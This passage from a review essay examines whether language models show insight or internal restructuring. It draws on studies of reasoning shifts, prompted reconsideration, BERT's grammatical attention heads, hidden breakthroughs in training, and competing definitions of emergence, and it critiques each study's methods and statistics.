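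The results for separate tasks are more informative. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a later relative of R1-Zero, took the same mathematics test without further training.

| Model | Task | Attempts with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
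| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

On crosswords, attempts with a shift were more accurate than those without one, but the difference was not statistically significant when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same clue. On mathematics, attempts with a shift were less accurate for every model.

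Models change course more often on hard problems, which explains some of the mathematics gap but not all of it. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap fell from 18.4 to 8.3 points for the smallest model, from 37.9 to 8.3 for the larger Qwen and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama.

But the remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, because there is more reason to change course when an attempt is going badly. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at one problem. Eighty start well, and 72 of those end correctly. The other 20 start badly and would all fail without a shift, but the model changes course in each of them and five end correctly. Only 25 per cent of the attempts with a shift are right, compared with 90 per cent of those without one, although the shifts raised the total number of correct answers from 72 to 77. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers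 would need to know how the same attempt would have ended without it.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also looked for a stage of training at which shifts begin to help, and found none. Their models gave such a change little chance to appear, however. Over its training, the smallest model improved from 31 to 35 per cent on mathematics and from 7.7 to 10 per cent on crosswords, and it remained near zero on Rush Hour.

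### Prompting a second look

A better test of whether reconsidering helps is to make the model reconsider. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let the smallest model answer, then queried it again with the added words "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. On the second try, the model corrected about 50,600 wrong answers and replaced about 23,500 right answers with wrong ones. Its accuracy rose by only 0.45 points on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

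On mathematics, a second look raised accuracy by 15.4 points for the fifth of answers the model had been least certain about, and by 5.8 points for the rest. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that uncertainty shows when a second look is worthwhile. The uncertain answers also had more room to improve, because 19.7 per cent of them had been right at first, compared with 35.9 per cent of the others.

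The benefit also varied between models. The larger Qwen gained 6.0 points on mathematics, but Llama lost 4.2. Where accuracy rose, some of the gain may have come from a second attempt rather than from the instruction to reconsider. A second query without that instruction would help separate the two effects.

The gains from prompting models to reconsider suggest that reconsideration is not always a symptom of failure, but they are weak evidence of insight. Rechecking can improve an answer without changing how the problem is understood, as when a person finds a slip in a long sum.

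### Were the models able to show insight?

The instructions may have affected how often models changed course. The crossword prompt told them to write the same "Wait, we need to reconsider" sentence if a check failed, so the models made some of the supposedly spontaneous shifts because they were instructed to. The prompt for GPT-4o, which judged the shifts, told it to be conservative because "these events are rare". That would tend to lower the count, which makes the low rate of shifts less surprising.

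GPT-4o's judgements matched the majority view of human volunteers on 18 of 20 attempts. The sample is small, and individual volunteers agreed with one another only about 70 per cent of the time, so even people were unsure what counts as a shift. Kou and colleagues found that using a language model to judge revisions could reverse a trend that appeared in human labels.

The mathematics prompt also limited answers to 750 tokens, which left little room to recover from a bad start and may have held the stronger models back. DeepSeek-R1 solved only about 53 per cent of MATH-500 here, whereas Kou and colleagues measured 89.5 per cent for a smaller model trained to imitate R1's reasoning. R1's results are also unclear because d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report its rate of shifts on mathematics as 0.25 per cent or less in their main text but around 5 per cent in their detailed results.

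Their experiment is therefore good evidence that small models rarely change strategy to their advantage in short answers, but much weaker evidence about large reasoning models that can write at length.

### Seven levers and a door

In *Grounding Before Generalizing*, Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared more recent models with people on a task that doesn't depend on words like "wait". The solver opens a door by moving two of seven levers in the right order, and has 30 attempts to find all three combinations that work. In one version, the three solutions share a first lever, and in the other they share a second lever. The models had fixed weights and received a written record of their earlier attempts. The human results came from a 2018 experiment with 80 people.

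People who found all three combinations needed an average of 7.4 attempts to find the first and 3.7 more to find the second. Claude 4.5 Sonnet sped up just as sharply, from 7.2 attempts to 2.6. The other three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, improved more gradually. Gemini, for example, went from 4.8 attempts to 3.3. Averaging is less of a problem here than in many studies of insight, because each solver's record is aligned at their own first success.

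Xiang and colleagues suggest that people learned from the first solution how the lock worked and could suddenly rule out whole classes of combinations. Such restructuring is plausible, but a simple rule would produce a similar drop in attempts. There are 42 ordered pairs of different levers, three of which work. A solver who tries new pairs at random needs 10.75 attempts on average to find the first. If the solver then keeps one lever of the successful pair in place and varies the other, 10 pairs remain, two of which work, and the next success takes about 3.7 attempts on average. A program that followed this rule from the start would speed up without changing how it represented the lock.

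Gemini's gradual improvement is also weak evidence that it lacked insight. It found every solution in every run and from the start needed fewer attempts than people did, so it had less room to speed up.

A second experiment tested whether knowledge of one lock helped with another that worked in the same way but looked different. People with earlier experience found their first solution in 5.0 attempts, compared with 9.0 for people without it. The models instead read a description of the solutions to another lock, and none of them found the first solution significantly faster. But after finding the first solution, Gemini needed only 1.1 more attempts to find the second, compared with 3.3 without the description. Gemini could apparently use the shared pattern only after finding one solution to the new lock.

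One sign of an insight is its lasting effect on how someone solves later puzzles, so this difference between people and models matters. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the people had worked through an earlier lock themselves and may just have got better with practice.

### Changes that leave no trace in the text

A model could also change how it represents a problem without writing anything about it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that their method would miss such changes. People who read 100 answers containing none of the listed phrases found no shifts, but they were looking only at the text.

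Researchers can look for hidden changes with *probes*, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Kou and colleagues cite 2026 work by Boppana and co-authors, in which turning points in the written reasoning occurred where probes detected a change in what the model seemed to believe. This suggests that at least some turning points accompany a real internal change. Kou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which preventing models from writing words like "wait" reduced their accuracy only slightly. The two findings are compatible if models often write such words after the change has already happened.

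An experimenter could test whether writing "wait" causes a model to change strategy by stopping an attempt just before the word appears and letting the model finish many times from there, sometimes with "wait" and similar words blocked. All the continuations would share the same beginning, so a bad start could not explain any difference between them. If the model changed strategy equally often with the words blocked, the words were not causing the change. Probes could then show whether the model had already begun to shift towards the new answer before the stopping point.

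## What does a jump in behaviour show about restructuring inside?

A reasoning model can change its approach without writing about the change. Similarly, a network can reorganise internally during training while its loss stays level. Its loss can also drop suddenly without any change in how it represents the task. In other cases, behaviour and internal structure change together, or neither changes.

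| | The representation changes | The representation stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour jumps | Attention heads in a language model specialise in grammatical relations, and its grammar soon improves abruptly | A two-layer linear network strengthens a feature it already has, and its error drops suddenly |
| Behaviour stays level or changes steadily | A nonlinear network's features turn towards the inputs that matter, while its loss barely moves | A one-layer linear network strengthens a feature it already has, and its error falls from the start |

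In the linear networks, which Saxe and colleagues solved, only the strength of the feature grows, so the sudden drop in the two-layer network is not evidence of a new representation.

In Kumar's nonlinear networks, the features had almost finished aligning with the relevant inputs before the loss fell, so using the drop in loss to date the reorganisation would place it too late.

These networks are tiny, so they show only that the combinations are possible. The grammar example comes from a full language model, and the evidence about it is more complicated.

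### How BERT learns grammar

BERT is a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained it from scratch on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds. As BERT learns, some of its attention heads come to follow grammatical relations. To predict "nests" in "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might attend to the verb and another to the adjective.

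The researchers measured this structure by using the heads' attention to work out which words in a newspaper text depend on which, then counting how many of these links were right. They tested grammatical ability separately, with pairs of sentences in which only one is acceptable. The model passes a pair if it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing would pass 50 per cent of pairs.

They dated each change by finding the time *t* that maximises

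[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

where *f* is the measure and Δ a fixed interval. If successive scores are 50, 51, 60 and 64, the gains are 1, 9 and 4, so the break comes at the score of 51, where the gain increases most. The formula finds a break in every curve, however gentle. It can date a jump, but the evidence that there was one has to come from the shape of the curve.

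BERT's loss fell sharply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, or roughly 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. The grammatical attention structure spiked at the start of this drop, and grammar scores rose sharply soon afterwards. The jumps also appeared with continuous metrics, so the scoring method did not cause them.

The order of events suggests that the structure made the grammar possible, but Chen and colleagues also give a reason for doubt. When they compared training runs with different seeds, the runs with more of the structure were not better at grammar. They therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

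total loss = prediction loss + *λ* × attention between grammatically related words.

A positive *λ* penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The last column is the average score on general language tests, after further training on each test.

| Treatment of the structure | Prediction loss | Grammar score | General language score |
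|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |

Penalising the structure reduced the model's lead over guessing from 24 percentage points to 17, so most of its grammatical ability survived. However, the penalised models showed no clear jump in either the structure or the grammar scores. The structure therefore seems to matter more for the abrupt arrival of grammar than for grammar itself. This is a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. They also remark that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it has lost.

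The penalty also affects more than grammar. The words grammatically related to a missing word are often the most useful ones for predicting it, so a model that can't attend to them as much will get worse at many things. The prediction loss and the general language scores did get worse. A penalty on attention to equally many unrelated words would help to show how much of the damage to grammar came specifically from reducing attention to related words.

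Rewarding the structure throughout training left the grammar score at 74 per cent and made prediction much worse. In these models, grammar scores began to rise sharply before the structure had finished growing, so Chen and colleagues suggested that the structure only has to reach some threshold.

The penalised models also had their own early break at around 6,000 steps, when their loss began to improve in a different way. Chen and colleagues infer that the models were forming an alternative strategy, one that uses the surrounding words with less regard for their grammatical relations and normally competes with the grammatical structure. When they lifted the penalty before this break, the structure appeared sooner than usual and its spike was larger, but when they lifted it well afterwards, no spike occurred. The models did worst when the penalty ended during the change.

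Once BERT had settled into the alternative strategy, further training did not produce the sudden switch to the grammatical one, even though the grammatical one would have worked better. In this respect, BERT differed from a person who drops a mistaken assumption. A network's final internal organisation can depend on what formed first, as it did in the networks that learned Markov chains.

### Breakthroughs under a smooth loss

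An average over many examples can hide sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that even the loss on a single example can hide them, because the example may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. They therefore split each change in the loss according to the direction in which the weights moved.

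For a short step in training, the contribution of one direction is approximately

slope of the loss in that direction × distance the weights moved in it,

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move 0.1 in each of two directions. If the loss on an example falls by 3 per unit of movement in the first and rises by 1 in the second, the contributions are −0.3 and +0.1, and the loss falls by 0.2. Adding up one direction's contributions over the whole of training gives a separate curve for that direction. The researchers chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply, then grouped the tokens whose curves had similar shapes.

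They first tried this on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 248 + 135, the ones digits add up to 13, so the model has to carry 1 into the tens. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the best group, only 51 per cent of the tokens involved a carry, about the share one would expect from random digits. When they grouped tokens by the curves for separate directions, the best group was 97 per cent carries.

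The researchers counted a breakthrough as hidden if it came, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened. By this definition, 36 per cent of the groups based on separate directions had hidden breakthroughs, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. The ordinary loss was smooth even on the subsets of data with hidden breakthroughs, and the jumps appeared only after the researchers had divided it by direction. The breakthroughs are therefore not simply jumps on subsets that are hidden by averaging over all the data.

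Such a jump need not mean that the model has learned anything suddenly. Suppose two weights, *x* and *y*, do exactly the same job, so that the loss depends only on their sum. Training raises *x* at a constant rate for the first half of a run and *y* at the same rate for the second half. The loss falls steadily, but the curve for *y* stays flat until halfway, when *y* abruptly starts to contribute. If we measured movement in *x* + *y* instead, we would see no breakthrough. Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice of directions is an open question.

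The match with carrying makes it less likely that the directions are arbitrary, since the method was not given information about which tokens involved a carry. But the 97 per cent comes from the best of many groups, and producing more groups gives more chances of finding a pure one. The definition of a hidden breakthrough also depends on when a curve bends most, using the same formula as for BERT, so even a very slight bend would count if it came late.

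A somewhat larger model, with 40 million weights, was trained on Wikipedia. The researchers kept 26 directions, and 22 of them had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These grammatical labels are less objective than the carries, because the researchers refined them by hand after looking at typical examples.

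In the two-layer linear network, the loss drops suddenly, but the strength of the feature passes through every value between zero and its final one. This is a counterexample to the suggestion by Kangaslahti and colleagues that a breakthrough marks a naturally discrete concept, which the model either knows or doesn't. To test whether a direction in the weights is responsible for a skill such as carrying digits in addition, an experimenter could move a later checkpoint's weights back along that direction alone and see whether the model can no longer carry but still gets sums right when no carrying is needed.

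*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) describes another way to look for stages, based on the shape of the loss around the current weights. The loss is *degenerate* there if some small changes to the weights leave it unaffected. In the two-weight network, for instance, doubling one weight and halving the other leaves the loss the same, because it depends only on their product.

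The measure of degeneracy, the local learning coefficient, comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. It is roughly the exponent *c* when the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum shrinks in proportion to *ε*^*c*. Two weights that matter separately, with a loss of *x*² + *y*², have a coefficient of 1. Weights that matter only through their product are more degenerate, and a pair of them has a coefficient of ½ near a solution.

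The researchers tracked this coefficient alongside the structure and behaviour of transformers in two learning settings, and they describe the connection they found as preliminary evidence of a fundamental link. The coefficient can be used without guessing in advance which ability or circuit will appear. It is limited as evidence of restructuring, however, because a change in it shows that the loss responds differently to small changes in the weights but doesn't identify what the network now represents.

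### A transition in the statistics of words

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, by Noah Hong and Tao Hong, makes a stronger claim about internal change from weaker evidence. Their model learned to write, one character at a time, in the style of Shakespeare. Around training steps 230 to 250, it began to produce longer words, and several statistics of its text changed together. The paper calls this "a genuine internal reorganization".

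Its main statistic comes from dividing the text into windows of 21 words and counting the correctly spelled words in each. The index of dispersion is

*D* = variance of the counts / average count.

If correct words occurred at random and independently, with no upper limit on their number, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution and *D* would be 1. *D* started near 1 and ended below it for correct words, and did the reverse for incorrect words. Hong and Hong interpret this as a switch in which correct words become regular and errors become random.

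A rising share of correct words would produce the same switch without any new regularity. A window can't contain more than 21 correct words, so the Poisson distribution is the wrong comparison. If each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average count is 21*p* and the variance is 21*p*(1 − *p*). Then

*D* = 1 − *p* for correct words, and *D* = *p* for incorrect words.

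The two curves are not independent evidence, since every word is either correct or incorrect. When 10 per cent of words are correct, the two values are 0.9 and 0.1, and when 90 per cent are correct, they are 0.1 and 0.9.

Around step 250, *D* for correct words temporarily returned towards 1. Text of uneven quality could have the same effect. If half of the words were correct on average, a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in the share of correct words between windows would give a *D* of 1.

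Hong and Hong also argue that the model got worse before it got better, as if it had to cross a barrier between two stable states. Their evidence is that the number of *different* incorrect words peaked at step 250. This number measures the variety of errors rather than their frequency. By this count, a text that repeats "th" 10,000 times contains one incorrect word, while a mostly correct text with 300 different misspellings contains 300.

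The way the model produced its text may have sharpened the change further. It normally chose the most probable character at each point, so a shift in a character's probability from 49 to 51 per cent could change the output completely. This rule puts a cutoff into the text, even though the statistics used to describe the text have none.

According to the paper, the correspondence between its statistics and changes in internal representations "remains open". In the experiment, the network's output changed within a narrow period in five training runs. The experiment included no measurements inside the network, so it belongs in neither column of the table.

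### Two accounts of emergence

Researchers often treat a jump as a sign that the whole system has changed. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes the view that emergent abilities are phase transitions in training. Whether this is right depends partly on what "emergence" means, and according to two recent arguments, a surprising score is not enough to establish it.

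Krakauer and colleagues take their definition of emergence from the study of complex systems. Engineers, for example, can predict a fluid's flow from bulk quantities such as pressure, without tracking its molecules. On this view, an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised, whether suddenly or gradually, so that a new and usually smaller set of variables explains and predicts what it does.

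They add that language models need closer inspection than fluids. Molecules are alike and follow the same simple rules, so if complex order appears, it must come from their interactions. Training adjusts every weight individually to fit a vast amount of structured text. A new ability might therefore reflect many separate pieces of information taken from the text rather than a simpler organisation, and a score can't show which.

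A computer program also shows why a sudden jump is not enough to establish internal restructuring. If a program works only when complete, its performance will jump when someone adds the last control loop. Krakauer and colleagues deny that such a jump is emergent. The same kind of jump occurs when a model learns the last of several skills that a task needs.

They name BERT's grammatical structure as a candidate for real emergence, because the loss fell as BERT formed a new structure that seems to permit a simpler description. The measurements only partly support this. Chen and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions needed to describe BERT's internal activity. It fell steeply just before the grammatical structure appeared, but then rose abruptly and was still rising when BERT's grammar improved. The new structure may still be simpler in another sense, since the number of dimensions is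 only one measure of simplicity and attention heads that follow grammatical relations are easy for people to describe.

Another of their candidates is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and appeared to form an internal model of the board. Later work described what it had learned as a large collection of rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence that the board model caused the transformer's predictions is weak.

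The philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends emergence on different grounds in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* A network can recognise a cat even though each artificial neuron in it only adds up its inputs and applies a simple function. Havlík argues that because the neurons interact nonlinearly, nobody can derive the network's abilities from a description of each neuron, and the only way to find out what abilities will appear is to train the network. He borrows this idea from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who calls a property weakly emergent if simulating the system is the only way to derive it.

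Havlík therefore rejects definitions that rely on model size, a loss threshold or the steepness of a curve. If people had only ever built very large models, they would have no small ones to compare them with and would see no jump, but the large models would have the same abilities, with the same causes. This is a good objection to defining emergence by a comparison between models.

His own criterion has the opposite fault of including too much. Almost everything a large network does depends on many neurons at once, including reciting a memorised sentence. If all of it is emergent, the word cannot distinguish an ability that came with a new representation from one that did not. The criterion also makes emergence depend on the state of mathematics, but the induction circuit did not become a different kind of thing when Muşat and colleagues worked out how it forms in a simple network.

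A network's abilities can develop predictably even when its weights are sensitive to tiny changes. As evidence that networks are unpredictable, Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as replacing all of them. But BERT's three training runs, each from a different seed, had entirely different weights, and grammatical structure still formed at much the same time in each. The details of the weights made little difference to the larger pattern in this case, which Krakauer and colleagues regard as typical of emergence. This stability has limits, since some runs in Zhao and colleagues' experiments succeeded and others failed.

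Their definition is more useful here because it concerns what happens inside the network, and a given case can fail to meet it. However, emergence in their sense is not the same as restructuring. A person who realises that plus signs can move has more possible moves to consider than before, so their view of the puzzle has arguably become less compact. A network could also replace one complicated representation with another, which would be restructuring without a simpler description.

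### A new representation or a change of control?

A network may also represent something long before using it. Löwe's networks, for example, received the colour of the dots from the start, but colour controlled their choices only after a gate opened. In Kumar's networks, by contrast, the features themselves changed.

Both kinds of change could produce the same jump, but experiments on the checkpoint just before it could tell them apart.

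| Experiment just before the jump | If a new representation is still to form | If an existing one is about to take control |
|---|---|---|
| Train a simple probe to read the answer from the network's internal activity | The probe does little better than it would have done much earlier | The probe already finds the answer |
| Strengthen the relevant signal without further training | Behaviour hardly changes | The ability appears at once |

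The probe must be simple, because a powerful one may solve the task by itself. In the parity task, for example, a probe that can multiply three inputs together could get the answer from the raw data, whatever the network had learned. Even a simple probe shows only that the information is present, and Barez and colleagues warn researchers to be careful about what they conclude from this. The network may never use that information, so the second experiment is necessary.

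The measure of BERT's grammatical structure records where heads attend, so its spike could mean either that BERT had just learned to represent grammatical relations or that it had begun to use relations already present in its internal activity. Baherwani and colleagues' experiment is clearer, because when they transplanted attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint, the rest of that checkpoint could use the information without further training.

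Human insight may include both new representations and changes in which existing representation is in control. Someone who has often seen the Necker cube flip already knows both orientations, so a flip changes only which one governs their perception. A matchstick solver who has never thought of a plus sign as two separate sticks may need a new representation, even though both sticks were visible all along. A change of control in a network is therefore as good a candidate for comparison with insight as a new representation, but the two are different, and anyone proposing a theory of the jump should specify which one it involves.

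### What would justify the inference?

A convincing case for restructuring begins with an internal measure that researchers choose before they look at the jump. A network has thousands of measurable properties, and some will bend near any given step by chance. If 100 irrelevant measures each had a 5 per cent chance of bending there, we would expect about five to do so. The measure that Chen and colleagues used is less vulnerable to this problem than most, because earlier researchers had developed it for finished models. The labels for the Wikipedia groups came afterwards, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test on a new training run.

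The timing also has to fit across several runs. An internal change that causes a jump can't begin after it, and checkpoints must be close enough together to show the order. Runs that jump at different times are especially informative. If the jumps come at steps 20,000, 30,000 and 45,000, and the internal change comes shortly before each one, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But if every run jumps at step 20,000, anything else that always happens around then could explain the jumps equally well. BERT runs with different seeds jumped at nearly the same time, which makes the result easy to reproduce but gives little evidence of this kind.

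Finally, researchers need to intervene on the structure while the network is learning, because removing it from a finished network can mislead in both directions. Chen and colleagues point out that a structure might lose its purpose but remain so entangled with others that removing it does damage. Conversely, some of Pythia's early induction heads mattered when copying first appeared but not at the end of training. If preventing the structure from forming removes the jump, researchers also need to show that an equally large but unrelated disturbance leaves the jump in place.

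These standards apply to people too, although researchers can rarely meet them. Krakauer and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer than most. People and monkeys learned two sets of pairings between symbols, each belonging to a different context. Through trial and error, both developed a pattern of activity that represented the context in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In people, verbal instruction could produce the same pattern within minutes. The experiment measured activity inside the brain and used instruction as an intervention, though the instruction acted on the person's understanding and not directly on the neurons.

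Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has yet demonstrated such a change in a language model. An experimenter could look for one by giving a model the pairings in its prompt, with and without a sentence explaining the two contexts, and comparing its internal activity on pairings it had not yet seen. The weights would stay fixed, so any new arrangement of that activity would have to come from the text. The experimenter could then suppress the new arrangement, leaving the sentence in place, to test whether the model's answers depended on it.
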